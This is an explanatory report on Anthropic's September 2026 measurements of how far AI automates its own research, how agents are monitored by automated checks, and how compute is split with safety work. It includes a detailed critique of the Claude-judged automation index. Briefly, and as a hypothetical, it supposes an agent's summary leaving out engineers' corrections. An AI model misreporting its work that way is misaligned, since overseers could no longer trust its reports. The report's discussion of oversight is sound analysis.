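# Anthropic's September 2026 measurements of the pace of AI development

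## What Anthropic published on 17 September 2026

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops Claude, a family of AI models that write text and code and carry out tasks on computers. Like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it is a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper proposes three measurements that people outside the labs could use to follow AI development: how much AI research and development is done by AI itself, how well a lab oversees what its AI agents do, and how a lab divides its computing power. It also gives Anthropic's own figures for each.

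Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. That month, an automated check blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that AI agents made. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. In a Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni (2026) described these figures as among the most detailed public views of how leading companies develop AI and said that Anthropic plans to publish them regularly.

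The Anthropic Institute, a part of the company that studies AI's effects on society, published the measurements. Anthropic has committed the Institute to releasing more detailed information about how AI tools have sped up the company's own work. A more immediate occasion was a call days earlier from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, saw the measurements as a step towards that plan because Anthropic described its methods so that other labs could apply them.

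### What the 26% claims

The 26% is the share of measured work that Claude led in August, by Anthropic's rating, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic rated its AI research and development on a six-level scale from the nonprofit research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to AI working with no human in the loop, and "AI leads" is the level just below the top. At that level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and the human only supervises.

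AI also contributed to most of the other three quarters of the work. More than 90% of all the work was rated "AI collaborates" or higher, and "collaborates" means that AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Nothing reached the top level. Subtracting the quarter rated above "collaborates" leaves roughly 65% of the work at that level, with less than 10% below it. By these ratings, the usual arrangement at Anthropic in August was still a person directing Claude closely.

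The 26% is the share of Anthropic's R&D work rated as led by AI, based on how much of a task AI did and how closely a person directed it. The rating does not depend on how long Claude took or whether the company produced better models any sooner, so the figure does not measure speed. It is not a share of discoveries either, because a tedious clean-up of old code can qualify as easily as a new training method. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) adds that the figures describe AI's role in Anthropic's work and do not compare its performance with that of human researchers, so an expert might have done better on a task that Claude led.

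### What AI research and development consists of

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, training, testing and improving new AI models. A model such as Claude is trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. It then goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this later stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the one that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

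A great deal of work surrounds those two stages. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next.

Running an experiment and choosing which one to run are different jobs. A typical experiment changes one thing about how a model trains and measures whether the result improves. Once someone has fixed the goal and the measure of success, most of the remaining work is writing code, launching runs and reading the results. Choosing an experiment takes what researchers call taste, a sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude could already match or outperform skilled people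 at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about goals. Epoch AI makes the same distinction in its proposal for a standard catalogue of AI R&D tasks, giving "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next" as examples of distinct uses of AI.

A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 illustrates how work was divided between people and AI. The company asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the hypotheses,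 designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in production.

### Agents, compute and recursive self-improvement

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, running code and using tools. Anthropic's staff used the chatbots of 2023 to 2025 for short snippets of code, which they copied into their editors. An agent can run the code itself, see what went wrong, change it and run it again, and it can pass parts of the job to other agents. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it had isolated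 an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. People cannot follow that many agents step by step, so Anthropic relies on automated checks to examine each action before it takes effect. The one-in-47,000 figure comes from those checks.

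Compute is the computing power that a lab uses to train, test and run its models. It comes from specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each and remain in short supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A lab therefore has to divide its compute between running experiments, training its next large model and serving paying customers. How it does so is some guide to its priorities, and Wheatley says Anthropic tracks the division for that reason.

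All three measurements relate to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own more capable successors without human work. In June Anthropic wrote that the field had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable, but that it could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Anthropic worries that if AI systems build their successors, people will depend far more heavily on being able to secure those systems, monitor them and shape their behaviour, and that a failure in any of these could carry over from one generation to the next. In December Kaplan put the company's position as "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

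Some people set a higher bar for recursive self-improvement than one model building its successor. The investor Ben Horowitz, quoted by EconoTimes, named four conditions for a cycle of models that create improved successors: lower computing needs, faster training, stronger capabilities, and gains that continue in later generations. In October 2026 he held that none had been met. The 26% does not settle that dispute, because it concerns how people and Claude share the work on the next model, while Horowitz's conditions concern whether each new model makes the next easier to build. Anthropic's figures fall short of even the simpler definition, since Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

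### Why public benchmarks cannot show how far a lab has automated its research

Much of what outsiders know about AI progress comes from benchmarks, standard tests of what a model can do. In SWE-bench, a model gets a piece of open-source software and a real bug report, and must fix the bug with a change that passes the project's tests. In CORE-Bench, it gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. According to Anthropic, that length rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

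Such tests are relevant to AI R&D because a model that cannot fix a bug or rerun an experiment will not be much use to a lab. But they measure performance on tasks the tester picked. How much of its research a lab has automated also depends on which tasks its staff hand over, how often they step in, and how much of the lab's work resembles the test. Two labs with equally good models could differ widely in these respects. Anthropic argued in June that only direct evidence from within the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

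Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once several score close to 100%, however much the models differ in usefulness to a researcher. Models went from low single-digit scores on SWE-bench to nearly full marks in two years, and from about 20% on CORE-Bench in 2024 to nearly full marks fifteen months later. METR ran into a similar limit when it found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR's existing tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

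That update covers public models, but a lab's staff may be using newer ones. Anthropic's June charts mark the period of internal access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's later release. An outside test run only after release will miss whatever the model did for the lab before then.

High scores can also mislead by making models seem more capable of real work than they are. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Someone who knew only the index might well have guessed that these models could take over a research group's work. Epoch is only one workplace, and its tasks differ from those of a frontier lab, but the result is a reason to be wary of using a ranking to judge how much real work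 models can automate.

### Anthropic's caveats

Anthropic presents the numbers as a snapshot from inside one company. They reflect its staff, tools and mix of projects in the summer of 2026, and don't cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind or any other company. The automation and oversight figures are for August, while the compute figure covers a single week, 13 to 20 July. That week may not have been typical, since a large training run or a deadline for a safety project could change how compute is divided from one week to the next.

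Anthropic also expects the numbers to shift if the labs coordinate on the pace of development. A lab that agreed to slow down might assign fewer agents to building new models, supervise the remaining ones more closely, or move compute into safety research. Any of these would change the figures even if Claude's abilities stayed the same. In later editions, a fall in the 26% could therefore reflect a decision by the company, and a rise could come from either looser supervision or a better model.

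Soni reports that Anthropic regards the 6% safety share as conservative, because when compute served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. For research that AI carried out, the safety share was 12%. According to IT之家, Anthropic also cautions that safety research often needs far less compute than training frontier models, so the share of compute is a poor proxy for a lab's overall safety effort.

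All of these figures come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot inspect, whereas they can rerun a public benchmark. To address this, Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. It says they will verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics, including ones like the three it published in September.

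## The six levels of automation, AL0 to AL5

The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho wrote three months before Anthropic released its figures. It appeared in Gradient Updates, Epoch AI's newsletter for more opinionated or informal pieces, and gives its authors' views, which Epoch AI as a whole may not share.

Denain, Kwon and Ho wanted a better way to forecast when AI will do AI research by itself. Forecasters usually extend trends in things that are easy to measure, such as training compute or the length of task a model can finish. Both are indirect measures of what forecasters want to know. METR's task-length tests, for example, do not cover coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. The three authors proposed listing all the work that AI R&D involves,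 so that forecasters can see which parts a trend covers and which it misses.

### Why the US jobs database was too coarse

Their model was O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations and the tasks and skills each involves. Economists who study automation rely on it because it lets them assess a job task by task, which is easier than judging whether a machine could do the whole job. They have used it to estimate what fraction of American workers hold jobs that language models might heavily affect, and how much AI might add to economic growth over a decade.

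The database is much less useful for AI research. Its closest entry to a researcher at a frontier lab is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which would describe nearly everything an AI engineer does. O\*NET's designers set out to cover the entire US economy before language models existed, so they could hardly have covered such a new and small field in detail.

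A single rating for a broad task hides uneven progress. Diagnosing and repairing a heating system, for instance, combines reasoning that a language model might manage with manual work that it can't do. In AI research, a task that included both writing an experiment's code and deciding whether the experiment was worth running would have the same problem.

### Epoch's list of tasks

Denain, Kwon and Ho drew up more than sixty tasks from a literature review and their own brainstorming. The tasks fall into six categories, which correspond to different parts of the research cycle and have their own inputs and outputs. In the fourth, "Run", the input might be a benchmark and the software for running it, and the output might be a set of final results. The three subcategories of "Run" are monitoring training and test runs, keeping large clusters of computers healthy, and keeping the systems that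 serve users stable. The subcategories contain individual tasks, such as watching a run in progress and catching problems as they emerge.

The authors split a task if they thought AI would plausibly automate different parts of it at very different times. They went into more detail on tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for the later stage of training, because people disagree about those. They also considered arranging the list by stage of model development, but then tasks like writing experiment code would have appeared several times.

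The authors then rated each task from 0 to 5 for how much they thought current AI automates it. They called these ratings "quite subjective" and hoped others would find better methods, such as tests inside the labs. They also suggested sorting a lab's internal records of AI use by type of task, which is close to what Anthropic later did.

### What each level means

The table gives the meaning of each level, using Epoch's names.

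| Level | Epoch's name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Work much as they would without AI |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large parts of the task | Direct AI closely, make the decisions and join the parts together |
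| AL4 | Leads | Does most of the task, start to finish, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the result |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task | Nothing, in Anthropic's version |

Anthropic kept the six steps in the same order and labelled them AL0 to AL5, but made the top one stricter. Epoch's highest rating allows "little or no human involvement", while Anthropic's AL5 means that no human is in the loop. A finished job that a person glanced at once before it went live could get a 5 on Epoch's scale, but would have to get a lower rating on Anthropic's. None of Anthropic's work reached AL5 under this stricter definition.

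Denain, Kwon and Ho judged from outside how far current AI automates each kind of task at frontier labs in general. Anthropic instead rated the work that its own people and agents did in a particular month, using its own categories, and had a separate copy of Claude assign the levels. A 4 from Epoch is therefore an opinion about the state of the technology, whereas AL4 describes how one company got a kind of work done. Epoch could rate a model highly on a task that Anthropic's staff still preferred to do themselves.

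### One failed data pipeline at six levels

Anthropic illustrates AL4 with a data pipeline that fails overnight. A data pipeline is a chain of programs that collects data, cleans it and passes it on, for example to a training run. 吕 (2026) describes the steps in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, a report for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. An engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the programs' logs and finds the cause. It writes a fix, tests it and deals with any new problems. It then reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation. The engineer checks the work and decides whether to put the fix into regular use.

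At AL0, the engineer would handle the same failure entirely without AI. At AL1, the engineer might ask Claude what an unfamiliar error message means, or have it tidy the note to colleagues afterwards, but would still do the repair in the usual way. At AL2, Claude might search thousands of lines of logs for the first error, or draft part of the fix. This could save a good deal of time, but the engineer would still work out what had gone wrong and review every line Claude wrote.

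At AL3, Claude would do much more, but one piece at a time. Suppose the engineer concludes that the pipeline failed because an incoming file had a new date format. The engineer tells Claude to write a converter, looks at the result, asks for tests, and decides what to do when one fails. Claude might write all the new code this way, but the engineer would still have made the diagnosis, chosen each step and put the pieces together.

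At AL5, Claude would notice the failure without an engineer handing it the report, then repair the pipeline and deploy the fix on its own authority. The staff might find out only if they later read the records.

These cases also explain how Claude can write most of a company's code while leading a much smaller share of its work. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a post for the Korean PyTorch user community, cites Anthropic's earlier figure that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. That figure includes both code Claude wrote under close direction and code from jobs it led.

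### Where AL3 ends and AL4 begins

AL3 and AL4 differ in who makes the decisions during a task. At AL3, a person makes them. At AL4, a person sets the goal and approves the result, and Claude makes most of the decisions in between.

Epoch's definition of level 4 lets the person correct the course, and a correction is a decision. Suppose an engineer tells Claude to fix a pipeline, Claude blames the wrong program, and the engineer points it to another one. A single correction seems compatible with Claude leading. After five, the engineer is directing the work closely, but the definitions don't specify how many corrections it takes before Claude is no longer leading.

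Claude is likely to need such corrections when it looks for the cause of a failure. In the conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), an Anthropic reliability engineer, described AI as superhuman at observing logs but said that it still had trouble telling causation from correlation when looking for the root cause of an incident. In the pipeline case, Claude might notice that memory use jumped just before the failure and try to reduce it, when the jump was only another symptom of the bad file. If an engineer has to supply the correct diagnosis, Claude may not have done most of the task, even though it did most of the typing. Newer models may need less of this help.

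The opening request can also be hard to classify. "Fix it" is a high-level request, but two pages of instructions that name the faulty program, the repair and the tests to run are closer to AL3. The engineer has made the decisions in advance, even if they leave Claude alone until it finishes.

The rating also depends on how much work counts as one task. An engineer might ask Claude to find an error, then to write a fix, then to test it, and Claude might handle each request from start to finish. All three requests could be AL4 if rated separately, but the repair as a whole looks like AL3 because the engineer chose the steps and joined them together. Two labs that worked in the same way could therefore get different results if one divided its work into smaller tasks.

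According to 吕, Anthropic concedes that the boundary between collaborating and leading is subjective, and that comparisons between labs would need a common method and third-party checks. The placement of that boundary greatly affects the published figure. If a slightly more generous reading had moved up a tenth of the AL3 work, which was about 65% of the total, the share that Claude led would have risen from 26% to more than 32%.

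### Where AL4 ends and AL5 begins

The line between AL4 and AL5 depends on whether a person is involved at all, so even very slight involvement keeps a job at AL4. One engineer might compare the pipeline's old and new outputs for an hour before deploying the fix, while another might read Claude's summary and approve the fix in ten seconds. Both jobs are AL4, although the result of the second depends almost entirely on Claude.

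Anthropic's staff data suggest that thorough checking is hard to keep up. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and employees had turned to monitoring agents and building tools that show what they are doing. This is still supervision, but someone who watches a dashboard of many agents knows much less about any one repair than someone who reads the code. Work could move a long way towards full autonomy like this and still be classed as AL4.

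Company rules can also keep work below AL5. If a lab requires a person to approve every deployment, no repair of this kind will reach AL5, however capable the model is. The absence of AL5 work is therefore not enough to tell whether Claude was unable to work alone or Anthropic chose not to let it.

A person may also have contributed to a task long before it was carried out. Suppose an engineer sets up an agent in January with a standing instruction to repair overnight failures, and the agent makes a repair in August that no one looks at. The engineer asked for the work, but it would be odd to say that they were in the loop. Agents that give each other work raise a similar question. 吕 reports that Anthropic's agents delegate tasks through a shared messaging system and correct one another's mistakes. If the agent in charge of the pipeline asks another agent to run the tests, no human takes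 part in the testing. The testing might seem to be AL5 if rated alone, while the repair as a whole is AL4 because an engineer approves it.

### Why averaging the levels is doubtful

AL0 to AL5 form an ordinal scale. Higher levels involve more automation, but the definitions do not make the steps between levels equal. Going from AL0 to AL1 hardly changes how an engineer works, while going from AL3 to AL4 hands most of the decisions to AI. The step from AL4 to AL5 removes the last human check, even though the amount of work that AI does may barely grow.

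Averaging the levels treats the steps between them as equal. Suppose Lab A does half its work at AL1 and half at AL4, while Lab B does all its work at AL3. The average level is 2.5 for Lab A and 3 for Lab B, so Lab B looks more automated. Now suppose AL1 saves 5% of the human effort on a task, AL3 saves 40% and AL4 saves 90%. These percentages are invented, but they keep the levels in the same order. Lab A now saves 47.5% on average and Lab B 40%, so Lab A is ahead. The levels alone are no basis for choosing between the two scoring methods.

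A conclusion from an ordinal scale is sound only if it would still hold after replacing the numbers with any others in the same order. Averages fail this test. The median, which is the level of the middle piece of work when all work is ordered by automation, passes it, and for Anthropic in August the median was AL3. The share of work at or above a given level also passes, so "26% at AL4" is better founded than an average level. Labs can also be compared safely in one case, when Lab A has at least as large a share as Lab B at or above every level and a larger share at or above at least one. No choice of scores that keeps the order will then put Lab B ahead.

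Shares have their own weakness, because they change only when work crosses the chosen line. If a lab moved a tenth of its work from AL0 to AL3, its engineers would notice a great change, but the share at AL4 would stay the same. The share would rise by ten points if a tenth of the work moved from just below the AL4 line to just above it, even though the engineers might hardly notice. Looking at the whole distribution is safer than relying on any one share.

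### What the levels leave out

An automation level doesn't measure how well the task was done. Whether Claude fixed the pipeline properly or just suppressed the error message and let bad data through, the repair would be AL4 if the engineer approved it. The level doesn't measure cost either, so a repair that used a few dollars of computing and one that used thousands get the same level if the engineer did equally little.

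The automation levels also don't measure how important or frequent a task is. O\*NET includes scores for both within each occupation, but anyone who combines automation levels into a total has to decide separately how much each kind of work should count. Epoch AI's authors faced this problem when they considered turning their ratings into a trend that forecasters could extend. They would need to know which tasks AI must automate to set off an "intelligence explosion", a period in which automated research makes AI progress massively faster, and they did not claim to know.

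A level also doesn't show who chose the task. The pipeline example begins when the engineer hands over the failure report, but by then someone has already decided that the pipeline is worth running and that the repair should come before other work. Choosing what to do can be rated only as a separate task.

Any list of this kind is also based on how people work now. The authors give the example of writing a memo to summarise results, which AI systems may not need to do if they can share their findings in other ways. They add that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, in which case the list would miss what mattered most.

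## How the R&D Automation Index is calculated

Unlike Epoch AI, Anthropic built its list of tasks from records of its staff's work in July 2026. It used the list to calculate the R&D Automation Index. Copies of Claude did much of the work of finding the tasks, gathering evidence about them and assigning their automation levels.

### Sampling the work

For each week of July, Anthropic randomly sampled 20% of the staff in its model research and development departments. A Claude research agent then read internal documents and Slack messages to work out what they had been doing, which produced a list of about 15,000 tasks. If each week's sample was independent, roughly six in ten of the departments' employees would have been sampled at least once in four weeks.

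Random selection is better than asking for volunteers, who might be unusually keen on AI. With so many tasks, random sampling also adds little error. If the 15,000 tasks were independent and each had its own rating, a share of 26% would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The real margin is wider because tasks from the same person or project tend to be alike, but mistakes in finding and rating the tasks probably matter more.

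Some of the work people do themselves may leave no written record, such as an hour spent puzzling over an odd result or a decision made over lunch. Work they delegate to agents leaves instructions, logs and summaries, and Wilmers and colleagues mention that Anthropic's agents also appear in Slack chats and schedule meetings. An agent that reads written records to list the company's work could easily overcount the delegated work and undercount the rest.

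Commenting on Anthropic's chart in September 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expected AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would still do what he called "interstitial tasks", which are hard to formalise but essential. One example might be noticing that two teams are about to run the same experiment. If the basket leaves out such work, the index could approach 100% while the lab still depended on people.

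### Sorting the tasks into categories

According to IT之家, Anthropic arranged the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level and 164 serving as broader headings. A hypothetical heading for training might contain one for failed runs, which might contain "finding the cause of a crash". Each of the finest categories has about 40 sampled tasks on average.

The index has about six times as many categories as Epoch AI's list has tasks, so broad entries should hide less uneven progress. Some can still be hidden, because the judge model rates whole categories rather than single tasks. If Claude led 22 of the 40 repairs in a category and people closely directed the other 18, the category still gets one level. The 26% is therefore the share of work in categories rated AL4, which may differ from the share of individual tasks that Claude led.

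Rating whole categories can also make the index jump. If Claude led 45% of the tasks in each of ten similar categories, and a judge rated each category at whichever level was more common, none of the ten would be at AL4. If Claude's share rose to 55%, all ten would be, although only a tenth of the tasks had changed level.

Anthropic then froze the list, which became its task basket. Statisticians measure inflation in a similar way, by tracking the prices of a fixed basket of goods, so that the result doesn't change merely because shoppers switch from beef to chicken. If Anthropic drew up a new list every month, the share at AL4 could rise just because staff were doing more of the kinds of work that Claude already led.

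### Assigning the levels

A Claude research agent looks for evidence of how the work in each category of the basket gets done and what part AI plays in it. The judge model, a separate copy of Claude, reads that evidence and assigns the category a level from AL0 to AL5.

This division means that the judge has no conclusion from the search to defend, and that people can inspect the evidence behind a rating. But the judge can't account for what the research agent didn't find. For example, an engineer might discuss a fault with a colleague, work out the cause, and then type a one-line request to Claude. The records would show a short request followed by a complete repair, which looks like AL4.

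Anthropic had used Claude as a judge before. For its June essay, a Claude judge rated whether coding sessions had succeeded, counting a session as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. In another exercise, the company took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It had various Claude models propose a next step, and a separate Claude judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. That judge could see how the session turned out. The index's judge has no such outcome to check against, because whether Claude "led" a kind of work is a matter of interpretation. The best available check is to compare its ratings with those that people would give.

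### Turning levels into a percentage

The index is a weighted share. Each category *i* has a level *L* and a weight *w*, which stands for how much of the total work it represents. The share of work that AI leads is the weight of the categories at AL4 divided by the weight of the whole basket:

$$\text{Share at AL4} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,L_i = 4} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This avoids averaging the level numbers, but the result depends on the weights. The invented basket below has five categories and two possible sets of weights.

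| Category | Share of sampled tasks | Share of staff hours | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | 40% | 15% | AL4 |
| Finding faults in training runs | 20% | 25% | AL3 |
| Interpreting results | 20% | 25% | AL3 |
| Preparing data | 15% | 10% | AL3 |
| Choosing the next experiment | 5% | 25% | AL2 |

The share of work that AI leads depends on how the five categories are weighted, even when Claude does the same work. Only code-writing is at AL4, so AI leads 40% of the work if the categories are weighted by number of tasks, 15% if they are weighted by staff hours, and 20% if they count equally. The share at AL3 or above is 95%, 75% or 80%, respectively.

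IT之家 reports the number of categories in Anthropic's basket but not their weights. Each obvious way to weight them has a drawback. Counting tasks is easy once the sample exists, but it gives a five-minute fix the same weight as a month-long investigation. The count also depends on how finely the research agent divided the work. If the agent recorded one repair as three tasks and another as one, the first would count three times as much.

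Weighting by staff hours avoids that problem, but a job loses weight as Claude takes it over, because people spend less time on it. Freezing the weights prevents further loss, but hours from July would already reflect all the work that staff had handed over by then. In the invented basket, this could be why code-writing makes up 40% of the tasks but only 15% of the hours.

With equal weights, each of the 378 categories would be worth about a quarter of a percentage point, so the 26% would correspond to roughly 98 categories. A task that someone does once a month would count as much as one that occupies a whole team. None of these methods measures importance. A poor choice of experiment can waste weeks of computing, while a slightly clumsy piece of code may do almost no harm, but a lab would probably struggle to put reliable numbers on that difference for hundreds of categories.

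### The check against staff

Anthropic compared the model's ratings with those of employees, who gave theirs without seeing the model's evidence. The model and an employee chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two employees chose the same level 35% of the time.

Withholding the evidence from the employees was a good precaution, because they might otherwise have deferred to it. It also meant the comparison tested the research agent as well as the judge, because an employee who knew about work the agent had missed could give a different rating. The comparison doesn't test whether the basket is complete or the weights are sensible.

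The model agreed with employees more often than employees agreed with each other. One likely reason is that employees know their own team's habits best. If one team lets Claude run a test from start to finish and another directs every step, people from the two teams could honestly rate the same category AL4 and AL3, respectively. A judge with evidence from both teams can choose the more typical level.

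Anyone who reliably picks the most common answer will match more people than a randomly chosen colleague does. If 60% of staff would put a category at AL3, 20% at AL2 and 20% at AL4, a judge that chooses AL3 matches 60% of them. Two randomly chosen employees match each other only 44% of the time (36% for both choosing AL3, 4% for AL2 and 4% for AL4). The judge's higher score is a sign that it is near the middle of staff opinion, not that it is more accurate than the staff.

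By the same arithmetic, the 35% looks rather low. If a judge matches 59% of employees and is within one level of 97% of them, two employees drawn at random should match at least 42% of the time, provided that the same pool of people rated the same categories. The two published figures may come from different categories or different staff, or the number of pairs may have been small.

### How much agreement chance would produce

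Two raters who both use AL3 most of the time will often agree even if neither has looked at the work. For example, if the judge and the employees each assigned levels at random in roughly the proportions of the August index (65% AL3, 26% AL4 and 9% AL2), both would choose AL3 in 42% of cases (0.65 × 0.65), AL4 in 7% and AL2 in about 1%. They would give the same rating about 50% of the time.

The observed 59% is only nine percentage points above the 50% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (0.59 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.18. Under the same assumptions, the 97% agreement within one level is only about two points above chance. Random ratings would be more than one level apart only when one rater said AL2 and the other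 AL4, so they would be within one level about 95% of the time.

This may be too harsh, because the ratings in the check may not have followed the proportions of the August index. The employees probably spread their ratings more widely across the levels. Two employees gave the same rating only 35% of the time, but if they had used the levels in the index's proportions, they should have matched about half the time by guessing alone.

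Suppose instead that employees put 5% of the work at AL1, 25% at AL2, 45% at AL3 and 25% at AL4, while the judge kept to the index's proportions. Chance would produce exact agreement 38% of the time and agreement within one level 87% of the time. Kappa would be 0.34, nearly twice as high as in the previous case. Anthropic's 59% exact agreement would be better evidence that the judge was responding to real differences between categories, though the match would still be far from close.

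### Which way the disagreements go

The direction of the disagreements matters more for the 26% figure than how common they are. The model and the employee were exactly one level apart in 38% of comparisons, the difference between 59% and 97%. These errors would largely cancel out in the total if the model's ratings were too high about as often as they were too low, but not if they leaned one way.

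If the judge rated 100 equally weighted categories in the August proportions, 26 would be at AL4. Employees might differ from the judge by one level on 38 of the 100. If they moved 13 categories down from AL4 to AL3 and 13 up from AL3 to AL4, with the other 12 disagreements lower on the scale, the share at AL4 would still be 26%. If they moved all 26 down, the share would fall to zero, and if they moved 38 up from AL3, it would rise to 64%. All three cases fit the published agreement figures equally well.

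A moderate lean in one direction is plausible, unlike the two extremes. If employees moved eight more categories down from AL4 than up to it, their ratings would give 18% instead of 26%. The AL3 and AL4 entries in a table comparing the judge's levels with the employees' would show any such lean.

Employees' ratings are also an imperfect standard. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude than they would have without AI. The company expected the true gain to be somewhat smaller than their median estimate. People who overestimate how much Claude helps them might also overestimate how much of a task it leads, and a judge whose ratings matched theirs would then be wrong too.

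### Claude grading Claude

An obvious objection to the index is that Claude grades itself. Claude finds the tasks, collects the evidence and assigns the level, and its agents also write some of the records that the evidence comes from. If an agent's summary of a repair leaves out two corrections from an engineer, the research agent may take the summary at face value, and the judge may then rate the work as AI-led. The copies of Claude work separately, but they have similar training, so one may well miss what another has missed.

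The error could also understate Claude's contribution. A model that habitually attributes its own ideas to the user would make people look more involved than they were. Either way, adding more copies of the same model would do little to remove a mistake they all make.

Anthropic accepts that the judge may repeat the errors it is supposed to check, and responds mainly by citing the comparison with staff. The model and the employee were more than one level apart only 3% of the time, which makes very large errors unlikely. The comparison is much weaker evidence against a modest bias at the boundary between AL3 and AL4.

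According to the Korean summary *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, outside verification would require a third party or another company's model to check the judge. Anthropic held a workshop where outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposed measurements. Such a review can improve the method but doesn't show whether particular ratings are right.

Giving Claude's evidence to another company's model would be a fairly easy way to test the judging, but that model would still depend on what Claude had collected. A fuller test would also repeat the search, but few companies would let a competitor's model read their internal messages. Evaluators with inside access, such as METR had for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), would be better placed to repeat both the search and the judging on a random sample of categories.

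Replacing the judge with a newer Claude could change the index even if nobody at Anthropic worked any differently, because the new judge might use a slightly different threshold between collaborating and leading. Having the old and new judges rate the same month would show how much of a change in the index came from the switch.

### Using July's basket for other months

Anthropic's series begins in February, five months before the July basket. IT之家 reports the February figure without explaining how Anthropic rated the months before July. Anthropic could have had the research agent search February's messages and documents for evidence on each of July's categories. This is feasible because written records last, but gaps in them could be mistaken for an absence of AI use. Asking staff would avoid that problem but would rely on their memory of habits that had changed quickly.

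Some of July's work may hardly have existed in February. A category such as "coordinating a large group of agents" would have few earlier examples, and leaving it out for February would mean comparing different sets of work in the two months. Work that people did in February but had stopped doing by July is missing.

Some of the work in the July basket may also exist only because Claude can do it. Anthropic's June essay describes staff using Claude for long-postponed clean-ups and exploratory tools that nobody would otherwise have made. In April, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. If similar projects were under way in July, they would raise the share of work that AI leads without replacing any work that people used to do.

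Before Anthropic published the index, a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, made a broader version of this objection, calling the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because it ignores how AI changes the work a company does. A fixed basket partly addresses this problem. If Anthropic began thousands of new clean-up jobs in September, they would not raise the index, because it would still use July's weights.

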